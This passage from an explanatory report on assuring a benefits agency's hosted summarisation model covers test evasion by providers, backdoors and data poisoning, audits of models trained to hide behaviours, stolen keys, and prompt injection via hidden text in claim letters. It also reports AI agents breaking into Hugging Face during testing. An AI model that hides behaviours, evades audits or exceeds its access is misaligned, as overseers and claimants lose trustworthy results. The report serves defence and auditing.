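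The formula also underestimates how many tests are needed, because the agency often can't recognise an affected answer. If it recognises only one in ten, finding a change that affects 1% of requests takes about 3,000 tests instead of 300. In 2025, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. By the formula, 18 tests would have been enough to detect them, but they went undetected for weeks, presumably because a degraded answer looked much like an ordinary mistake.

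Compressing the model may affect every request but make only a few summaries worse. The agency would need about 11,600 summaries from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the earlier example's rise from 10 to 14 omitted diagnoses per 1,000 summaries, at the usual 5% significance threshold. A check with border inputs might detect the compression from 15 one-word answers, but it would not show whether the model omits more diagnoses.

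The agency can therefore run a small test for change every day and use the large test on old claims only when the small one raises an alarm. If the daily test has a 5% error rate, it would raise about 18 false alarms a year on an unchanged service. Requiring failures on two consecutive days would reduce that to about one, if the chance errors are independent.

### Providers that recognise the test

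All of this assumes that the provider treats test requests like any others. A provider that recognises them can answer them with the genuine model and send ordinary claims to a cheaper model. Running more tests then doesn't help, because none of them reaches the cheaper model.

A provider can easily recognise published benchmark questions, or the letter "x" sent every hour, and evade the test. Cai and colleagues list this kind of evasion among the attacks that defeat benchmark tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to avoid detectable patterns, but it compares the service with an authentic copy that the tester runs, so it doesn't suit a customer without the weights.

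The benefits agency can disguise its tests by mixing old claims into the day's work, using the same account, the same prompt and the usual working hours. Old claims are a good test of harm but a less sensitive test of change than border inputs, so the agency may want to use both.

A provider can also make testing harder without recognising which queries are tests. In September 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that OpenAI had begun requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own service. This makes a one-token test more expensive, though the reason for the change may have been unrelated to monitoring.

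A host that compresses a model to save money and regards this as maintenance seems unlikely to evade tests deliberately. Its engineers would have to build a system for recognising auditors, which would turn an arguable breach of contract into plain deception. Chauvin and colleagues add that being caught evading the tests would damage the provider's reputation more than the undisclosed change itself. An intruder or a government has less to lose. Either could escape the tests without recognising auditors if it altered the model's behaviour only for certain claimants.

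### Records and re-runs

A provider that cooperates can produce much stronger evidence. For example, it can keep a compact record of the model's internal calculations for each answer, which a checker can later compare with its own calculations.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes such a record. As the model processes a claim, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The provider picks the largest values in a hidden state and encodes them, with their positions, as a polynomial. The checker runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the values with the record. Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The checker counts how many exponents differ and measures how far apart the mantissas are. Different chips normally produce slightly different values, so the record passes if the differences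 stay below set thresholds.

A match is evidence that the agreed weights processed the text. A hidden line in the system prompt should cause a mismatch, because the provider's model would have processed different text from the checker's.

*DiFR* (2025) checks the words instead. A model's random choices come from a number called a seed, so a checker that knows the seed can repeat them. The checker feeds the service's answer through the trusted model and calculates which token the model should have chosen at each position. Each calculation starts from the service's preceding text, so one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons. Occasional mismatches are normal where two candidates were nearly tied, but a different model or setting should produce more of them. This is stricter than a two-sample test, which shows only that the answers are statistically consistent with the right model.

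Both methods require the checker to have the weights, so the benefits agency can't run them itself. A developer could use them to check a model that someone else hosts. If the agency distrusts the developer, it needs an independent auditor with a copy of the weights. The auditor should compare the hash of that copy with the one in the contract.

Checking takes roughly as much computing as having the model read the text once, which is about two arithmetic operations per weight per token. The agency's summariser has 70 billion weights, so checking a claim and summary of 3,000 tokens in total takes 420 trillion operations, or about a second on a pair of H100 chips. Holding the weights securely is likely to cost the auditor more than the checking does.

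### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the agency check which model produced an answer without seeing the weights. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, much as a hash does. For each answer, the host turns the model's calculation into a large set of equations and produces a proof that they all hold. The agency checks the proof against the commitment. If the proof passes, the agency knows those weights turned that input into that output, without having to trust the host or a chip maker. The agency still has to check that the input in the proof includes the system prompt it approved.

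The difficulty has been how long a proof takes to produce. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by proving time per weight and per token. The table converts those figures to seconds per billion weights and 1,000 tokens, and gives total times where the number of tokens is unknown.

| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 21.8 seconds in total | Yes |
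| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388.3 seconds in total | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 30.2 seconds per billion weights and 1,000 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 0.48–0.75 seconds per billion weights and 1,000 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | A much larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token | 0.56 seconds per billion weights used and 1,000 tokens | Yes |

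The systems ran on different hardware, which accounts for part of the improvement. The proofs also differ slightly, because zkLLM approximates some of the model's functions, while Sable proves an exact calculation with every rounding step fixed in advance. A provider using Sable would have to run the model in that form.

A proof for one 3,000-token claim on the agency's summariser would take 101 to 158 seconds at Sable's speed and about an hour and three quarters at zkLLM's. These estimates assume that proving time grows in proportion to model size and text length, and long documents may take longer than that. Even so, MIRI's remark that proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude may be going out of date, since Sable takes roughly a hundred times as long as the single reading pass.

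The agency has little work to do. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the source of the figure for the 7-billion-weight model, reports that the zkLLM proof took up 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model one layer at a time, with proofs of about 3.6 kilobytes for each part of a layer. Its tests covered only narrow layers, up to about the width of the smallest GPT-2, and the time for attention, one type of component, grew with the width.

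*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a check that needs less computation. The provider commits to all the model's intermediate values in a hash tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along one path through the network. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, but checking it takes 12.44 milliseconds. Because each check covers only part of the calculation, it gives less assurance than a full proof. The check also reveals some of the weights, which a developer may not accept if the customer does the checking.

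The agency could demand proofs for a random sample of summaries rather than for every one. The host would attach a commitment to each of the day's 400 summaries, covering its input, seed and output, and the agency would then pick ten at random to be proved. The host could not prepare for the test, because it would learn which ones were picked only after sending them all. If another model had written one of the ten, the host could produce a valid proof only if the agreed model would have written exactly the same words. At Sable's speed, ten proofs would take 17 to 26 minutes on one chip. If the host sent 1% of claims to a cheaper model, the agency would have about a 95% chance of finding out within 30 days.

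## Backdoors planted before delivery

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the agreed weights produced a summary, but not that those weights were uncorrupted when the developer committed to them. Signatures, hashes and attestation have the same limit. If an attacker corrupted the model before the developer signed it, these checks will still pass.

The main worry is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that somebody trains into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Suppose the agency's summariser leaves out a claimant's earnings whenever a covering letter contains an odd phrase. A dishonest claims adviser could sell that phrase to clients. Rerunning old claims would not expose the backdoor, because none of them contains the phrase.

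### Other causes of a bad summary

A model can omit something important from a summary because of data bias rather than a backdoor. If its training data contained few letters about chronic fatigue, for instance, it may leave the condition out. Nobody planned this bias and no trigger switches it on, so it affects ordinary claims, and the agency can measure it by testing enough of them. A restriction that the developer disclosed before the sale isn't a backdoor either, because it isn't hidden.

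Malicious code in a model file can run as soon as somebody loads the model, and it attacks the machine rather than the summary the model writes. In July 2026 Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* described such flaws in Diffusers, a code library downloaded about seven million times a month. Its developer, Hugging Face, runs a popular site for sharing models. A malicious model could run its own code despite a safeguard against unreviewed code, because the library checked the files at one point and loaded the code at another. Hugging Face had released a corrected version in May.

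An engineer can look for malicious code by reading the files, or refuse to run any code that comes with a model. Neither precaution works against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists of numbers that look like all the others.

### Poisoning the training data

An outsider might plant a backdoor without breaking into the developer's systems, by publishing text that the developer later collects for training. This is called data poisoning. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

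Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A poisoned model should write normally until the trigger appears, then produce gibberish.

The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, a score for how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution from the additional clean text they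 are trained on.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. They taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data included 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, so a dishonest contractor might be able to plant a backdoor, although the researchers note that how practical this would be is less well studied.

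The study makes poisoning look much more practical than before, because one person could write 250 documents. But it does not show that anyone could backdoor a leading commercial model this way. The largest model tested has less than a fifth as many weights as the agency's summariser. The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them collected and past the developer's filters. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives the realistic safety training that follows. In a smaller experiment, where a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

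The behaviour the study tested was also fairly harmless, because a caseworker who received a page of gibberish would open the file instead. Teaching a model to drop a claimant's earnings from an otherwise fluent summary is a more precise task, and the study leaves open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Someone who trains a model has far more control over it than someone who publishes web pages. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what such a person could hide, using the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a "backdoor key", which lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested.

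The theorem assumes that the attacker trains the model and then hands it over. It applies only to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject".

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from one that an honest trainer would have produced. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Black-box undetectability assumes that the person looking for the backdoor can only send inputs and read the answers. White-box undetectability is stronger because it holds even when that person also has the weights.

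The last premise is that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Modern cryptography rests on similar assumptions. Nobody has proved them, but the people who rely on them have strong reasons to look for counterexamples. Goldwasser and colleagues then give two main ways to plant a backdoor:

| | Signature-based backdoor | Backdoor in the random numbers |
|---|---|---|
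| What the attacker changes | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
| Undetectable to someone with the weights? | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Hardness assumption | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Lattice problems for one type of network; the planted clique problem for the other |
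| Can someone who sees a triggered input make new ones? | No | Yes |

In the signature-based backdoor, the attacker adds a checker to the model that treats part of each input as a possible digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Someone who studied the weights might still notice the checker, because nothing in the design hides it.

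The other construction is more surprising because the attacker can run exactly the training method the customer asked for, on exactly the customer's data. For one of the two network types, the model computes:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application, and the trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random before training sets the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ so that, for a secret list of numbers k, every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the application then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the whole sum, so a rejection becomes an approval. To tell these gᵢ from honestly drawn ones, an inspector would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

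The white-box result does not cover language models, which have many layers. Training also repeatedly adjusts the random numbers a language model starts from, which might destroy a backdoor hidden in them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could persist. The black-box result is closer to the agency's situation. It formally covers only classifiers, but a hidden signature checker doesn't seem to depend on the answer being a category. If a developer built one into the summariser, an agency that could only send claims and read summaries would have essentially no chance of finding it.

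Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a skilled trainer can plant some backdoors in classifiers that nobody can detect. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors is "impossible" goes further than this theorem, which does not rule out detecting the cruder backdoors that an attacker might actually use. They also suggest that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

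### Why poisoning gives weaker protection

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, develops this point for attackers who can only poison data. Such an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the model can learn that rule only from labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. If the attacker's training procedure can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the model can't learn it either and the attack fails.

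Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, and both stayed at chance level when it depended on a secret that cryptographers consider hard to recover. The argument does not contradict the 2022 theorem, because the attacker in that theorem tampers with the random numbers or the model itself.

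The defender in this argument needs the weights and many triggered inputs. Kaneko accepts that having the weights does not provide those inputs, and that an attacker can make them rare. The benefits agency can therefore use the result only after someone has exploited the backdoor often enough to leave evidence. If caseworkers find a group of summaries that all omit earnings, the agency should keep the original claims, because the developer could use them to identify the trigger. Blocking one phrase may not be enough, since a trigger can also be a writing style or sentence pattern that an attacker can reproduce in new wordings.

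### Searching for hidden behaviour by asking questions

The agency could also question the model instead of waiting for an incident. Asking it directly whether it has a backdoor is unlikely to work, because whoever planted the behaviour can also train the model to deny it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well more thorough questioning works. They built 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the same size as the agency's summariser. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained it further not to disclose that behaviour.

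An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as successful if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

When the agent could only chat with the model and write its system prompt, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best with three tools that used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts, succeeding in 52% to 58% of runs. None of the three required reading the weights, and tools that examined the model's internal calculations did worse overall. This is moderately encouraging for a customer that doesn't hold the weights.

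However, the three best tools need more than ordinary chat access. One writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Another sends raw text without the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's, and the third has the model write the user's next message. A hosted service may allow none of these. The agency should ask for all three as part of its test access, because without them 35.5% is probably the better estimate of what it could achieve.

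Even that figure is probably too optimistic for a backdoor. Several of the 14 behaviours, including flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary conversations, and the agent found those most reliably. A backdoor with a rare trigger would not show up there. The agent also knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would wrongly flag a model without one.

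The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. When the model had learned from example conversations and was then trained not to confess, using the stronger of two methods, the advantage of the best tools mostly disappeared. An attacker who trains the behaviour more carefully is therefore likely to be much harder to catch.

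### What scanners need

Most newer detection methods require more access than a customer of a hosted service has. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, exploits the tendency of models to memorise parts of their training data. It has the suspect model write text without a prompt, in the hope that the trigger will appear, so the tester doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

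These results are good, but they come from models with at most 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a different backdoor, triggered by an obsessive style of writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor. This may be because a writing style gives the model less to memorise than a fixed phrase does. The paper's own detection method uses activations, the values a model computes internally as it runs, so it also requires access to the model itself.

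An inspector who has the weights may be able to find a backdoor without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic calculated from the weights alone. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, it ranked part of the trigger above every other token in the vocabulary. The two models tested were tiny by current standards, with a few hundred million weights each. An attacker who knew about the method could also defeat it completely without weakening the backdoor.

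Knowing the trigger makes the inspector's work much easier. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language when given a known trigger. The models' internal features could be used to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Disabling some of those features also suppressed the behaviour, though they were not always the ones that detected the trigger. A developer could use this kind of analysis to repair a model after an incident.

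Detecting a backdoor as it takes effect may also be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers did this by reading the activations of deliberately backdoored models, scoring above 99% on a standard accuracy measure. A host could run such a classifier on every claim, but on a hosted service the agency would depend on the developer or host to install it and report the alarms. The classifier would therefore help only if neither of them had planted the backdoor.

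Some detection methods don't need the weights. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes one for models that write computer code. It looks for security flaws in the code, which have a recognisable form. An omission from a summary is harder to recognise because the scanner would need the contents of the claim file to detect it. Scanners can also perform badly outside their intended use. In the paper's test, an older scanner called BAIT flagged every clean model as poisoned.

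The agency can reduce the harm from a backdoor without finding it. It could have a second model, from an unrelated developer, summarise the same claims, and send a claim to a caseworker when the two summaries differ seriously. An insider at one developer would then have to corrupt both models. The second model gives less protection against poisoned web pages, because both developers may have collected the same ones. It also roughly doubles the number of summaries the agency pays for.

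### Records of how the model was made

A developer can extend the provenance record for a release back through training to include the data, the settings and the people who approved each stage. A bill of materials is a simpler list of components, such as the base model, the fine-tuning datasets and the software libraries. Suppliers already provide such lists for ordinary software, and common formats now have fields for models and datasets.

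A bill of materials is most useful when someone discovers a problem elsewhere. If researchers find poisoned documents in a public collection of medical letters, an agency with a bill of materials can check the same day whether its summariser was trained on that collection. Without one, the agency has to ask the integrator, which has to ask the developer, and caseworkers may use suspect summaries for weeks in the meantime.

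These records provide little evidence about whether the training inputs were tampered with. An entry for a web crawl of 260 billion tokens would look the same with or without 250 poisoned documents in it. The developer also writes the records, so a dishonest one can omit anything. Still, a detailed record makes lying riskier, particularly if the developer signs each entry as training proceeds, because an investigator can later compare the entries with the stored data and with copies of the model saved during training.

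Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger kind of record, in which the developer proves mathematically that it ran the agreed training method correctly. Their own backdoor construction shows why the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The customer could supply these numbers, the developer could prove that it drew them honestly, or several independent servers could generate them together. All of this would cost considerably more than the training itself. It also works only when the customer has specified the training method and the data, which a benefits agency buying a finished commercial model has not done.

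The more realistic option is to have a third party inspect the weights. A developer that wouldn't give the weights to a benefits agency might let a national AI institute or a specialist company examine them on the developer's premises. The inspector could run several scanners, use the questioning tools that a hosted service doesn't offer, and search the fine-tuning data for repeated odd phrases. Its report should include the hash of the weights it examined. The agency could then use attestation to check that the service still runs those weights.

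One inspection can serve every customer of that version, so a large buyer such as GSA could arrange it on behalf of smaller agencies. But the agency should treat a clean report only as evidence that known methods found nothing in that version. A clean result makes crude poisoning by an outsider less likely. It is much less reassuring if the suspect is the developer, which knows which scanners the inspector will use and can run them on the model beforehand.

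### Models from public repositories

A bill of materials should also list the source of the base model, because an integrator may have downloaded it from a public site, where anyone can upload an altered copy of an open model, instead of licensing it from the developer. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 whose labels showed that their safety filters had been removed. The uploaders announce these changes, so they are not backdoors, but someone could just as easily upload a model with a hidden change and an innocent description.

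The site itself could also be attacked. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that users host on the site. The company had also verified that its published software packages and container images were clean, but was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customers' data.

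Hugging Face later reported that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and that the breach had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the intruders had gained write access to some systems, though the company found no unauthorised change to its code or packages. These findings cover only what the company examined, according to the post.

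The company's account is reassuring, and nothing public contradicts it, but an integrator doesn't have to rely on it. If the integrator recorded the hash of its base model before July, it can download the model again and compare the hashes. Otherwise, it can check the developer's signature, if the developer signed the model and kept the signing key outside the repository. The agency should ask the integrator for the result and for the exact repository and version it used.

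## Misuse of the customer's own accounts, prompts and data

Someone who wants to change the agency's summaries could steal an administrator's password and edit the system prompt, or change a page of the guidance that the model uses. This may be easier than corrupting the model or breaking into the site it came from. The weights would be unchanged, so they would still match their hash. The agency controls its accounts, prompts and guidance, so it can protect them without the supplier's cooperation.

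Unauthorised access at this level means that someone without the agency's permission uses its account, reads its requests and answers, or changes the configuration it controls. All three can affect the summaries, and a changed prompt does so directly. An intruder who only reads the prompt and some past summaries can learn what the model tends to leave out, and sell that knowledge to claimants. SecurityBrief US reports that Google has seen thefts of prompts and proprietary models from organisations in several sectors, including government. A thief who only wants free use of the model can still exhaust the agency's quota, leaving caseworkers without summaries of that day's claims.

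### Stolen keys and logins

Anyone who copies the agency's API key can send requests that the supplier will treat as the agency's. A login to the administrative console, where staff manage the account, can give an intruder more control.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content on Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, the thieves had scraped the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December. Masada, a Microsoft lawyer, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the company had revoked the group's access and that a court order allowed it to seize a website the group relied on.

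Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of the alleged developers, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It says the group altered the capabilities of the services and resold access along with instructions for making material such as intimate images of celebrities. This is Microsoft's account as plaintiff, and it does not suggest that the answers customers received changed.

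The thefts of AI access reported in 2026, which security companies call "LLMjacking", were mainly about money. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes cases that Google and its incident-response company, Mandiant, investigated. One thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The stolen access supplied Jet Night, a service that sold unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. In several other cases, the victim had switched its AI services off, and the intruders switched them on.

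A key can also gain access to more services after its owner publishes it. Following Google's documentation, website owners had put Google Cloud keys in public web pages, and some of those keys later gave access to Gemini. According to PPC Land, a stranger could use such a key to read files the owner had stored through Gemini. One user claimed to have lost $82,314 in two days, but The Hacker News (2026) could not establish whether anyone had exploited the flaw. An agency that adds a language model to an existing cloud account should therefore check what its old keys can now do.

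A stolen key can implicate the agency in other crimes too. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that a criminal seller was marketing an automated hacking tool that runs on other people's keys. The key's owner pays for the attacks, and the supplier's records would presumably show the requests coming from the owner's account.

### Prompts and reference documents

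In some systems, an attacker may need only a flaw in an ordinary web application to edit the prompt. In February 2026 the security company CodeWall aimed an AI agent at Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consultancy McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says the agent found 22 addresses that required no login and inserted database commands into a request to one of them. Within two hours it could read and write the production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages and Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall did not change the prompts, but an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command.

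McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of hearing about them, and an outside investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. The same article cites an analyst who thought CodeWall had probably found a serious flaw but overstated what it had demonstrated. D'Angelo adds in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish the exact commands, so outsiders cannot confirm its account. CodeWall also sells this kind of testing. Still, any agency can check whether its own prompts are stored in a database that its public-facing software can write to.

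More people can usually edit the reference documents than the prompt. For example, the agency's guidance might include an instruction for the summariser to list all earnings from the past six months, and someone using a caseworker's stolen login could change "months" to "weeks".

1. A claim arrives with payslips from four months ago.
2. Search software looks through the document store for passages relevant to the claim and finds the page on earnings.
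3. It adds that page to the prompt, alongside the claim.
4. The model follows the altered guidance and leaves the payslips out.
5. The caseworker sees a tidy summary with no earnings and approves too large a payment.

If 5% of the agency's 400 daily claims include earnings of that age, 20 summaries a day will be wrong, even though the model has followed the agency's own guidance exactly.

| | Altered guidance page | Altered model |
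|---|---|---|
| Who can make the change | Anyone who can edit the document store | Developer, host, or an intruder with their access |
| Which summaries change | Those for which the software retrieves that page | Possibly all of them |
| Hash of the weights | Stays the same | Changes, if somebody altered the weights |
| Short tests that bypass the store | Miss the change | May detect it |
| Old claims rerun through the whole system | Reveal the change if they contain older payslips | Reveal it if the damage is common enough |
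| Repair | The agency restores the page | The supplier restores the model |

The agency can restore a page in minutes, but it also has to find the claims it got wrong. If it discovers the edit after 30 working days, about 600 claims need correcting. A log of which passages the software retrieved for each claim would narrow the search. Without one, the agency might have to recheck all 12,000 claims.

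An attacker who can only add documents may do nearly as well as one who can edit existing ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that look up documents before answering, cites an experiment in which five crafted documents produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. Those documents had to rank above others in the store to be retrieved, whereas the software already retrieves the altered page on earnings.

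### Customer fine-tuning and connected tools

The agency might also pay the supplier to fine-tune the model on its past summaries. The supplier's original weights would stay intact, but the agency would use a version trained on its own examples. An employee who removed earnings from a few hundred of those examples could teach the model to omit earnings. Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that adding many more clean examples would not necessarily weaken the effect.

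Correcting the training examples afterwards does not repair the model, so the agency would have to go back to an earlier version or pay for the training again. Someone who did not write the examples should approve them, and the agency should keep a hash of the approved set, though it cannot use the hash to verify that the supplier trained only on that set.

If the summariser can look up payment histories, it also depends on the tool that supplies them. Many such tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software. A corrupted tool can return false figures or include instructions in the text it sends to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports a study by the company Ox Security in which 67% of MCP servers ran on machines their publishers controlled. Customers could not check what code those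 machines ran, and the agency has much the same difficulty with a hosted model.

Tools can also give an intruder a way into the rest of the network. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* warns that one exposed MCP server can give attackers access to internal files and databases. The benefits agency can avoid most of this risk by giving the summariser only tools that the agency runs itself, with read-only access to the records the summariser needs.

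### Instructions hidden in claim files

An attacker can carry out prompt injection without a stolen login, by putting instructions in material that the model will process, such as a claimant's covering letter. The model receives its system prompt, the guidance and the letter together as text, and can treat a sentence in the letter as an instruction.

*CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes research on text that is invisible on the page but still reaches the model, and on altered fonts that make the displayed letters differ from the ones the software extracts. A dishonest adviser could instruct the model to report no savings by adding a line of white text on a white background to a client's letter. A caseworker who opens the letter may see nothing unusual.

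Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest published rates of successful prompt injection among current models. In Anthropic's July figures, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. Anthropic published the comparison and has an interest in the result, but the test came from an outside security company, Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

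Gray Swan also runs public competitions on this kind of attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on an early one and analyses about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Each attacker controlled one part of an email, file or web page, could see the conversation leading up to it, and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model took that action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

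In one scenario close to the agency's work, a marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Real attackers usually know less about the system than these competitors did, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an adviser who submits hundreds of claims gets hundreds of attempts, and can learn from the decisions which wording worked.

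Most of these scenarios involved an agent taking an action, such as running a command. An attacker only needs a summariser to write something false, which may be easier to achieve. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents from source material. Instructions planted in the source succeeded 57.0% of the time, averaged across models and attack types, and those meant to falsify the content worked best. Success rates differed between models, but the task is closer to summarising claims than most of Gray Swan's tasks are. The agency should plant instructions in some old claims and measure how often they succeed on its own system.

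Filters that look for injected instructions can also stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, which discards any document it flags. Against one attack on a small model, it blocked slightly more attempts than the researchers' own defence did. But the agent completed only 16.19% of the users' real tasks, because the discarded documents held information it needed. A benefits agency can't discard a claimant's medical letter just because a filter flags one line, but it could send the letter to a caseworker instead.

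The agency can keep invisible text from reaching the model by converting each page to an image and having the model work from that. This does not stop visible instructions, such as ones on page 40 of a medical file.

The same article reports that, in three of four set-ups, models retrained on a larger collection of successful attacks were easier to hijack than those retrained on a smaller one, probably because the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in new words. The test was small, with 40 tasks chosen because they were vulnerable. Even so, if a supplier says its model has withstood thousands of attacks, an agency should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

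### What pinning a version proves

Pinning means requesting one specific version of a model instead of using a general name that the supplier reassigns to each new release. If the agency has a delivered copy of the model, it can pin a version by its hash and refuse to load anything else.

On a hosted service, the agency can pin only a name, such as "version 3.1", and the host's software looks up which file that name points to. If the supplier alone controls the lookup, pinning proves only that the agency asked for version 3.1. The supplier's software also writes any version label on the answer, and would write the same label for a compressed copy. To check which model answered, the agency needs attestation that covers the weights, an auditor's inspection or, less conclusively, statistical monitoring of the answers.

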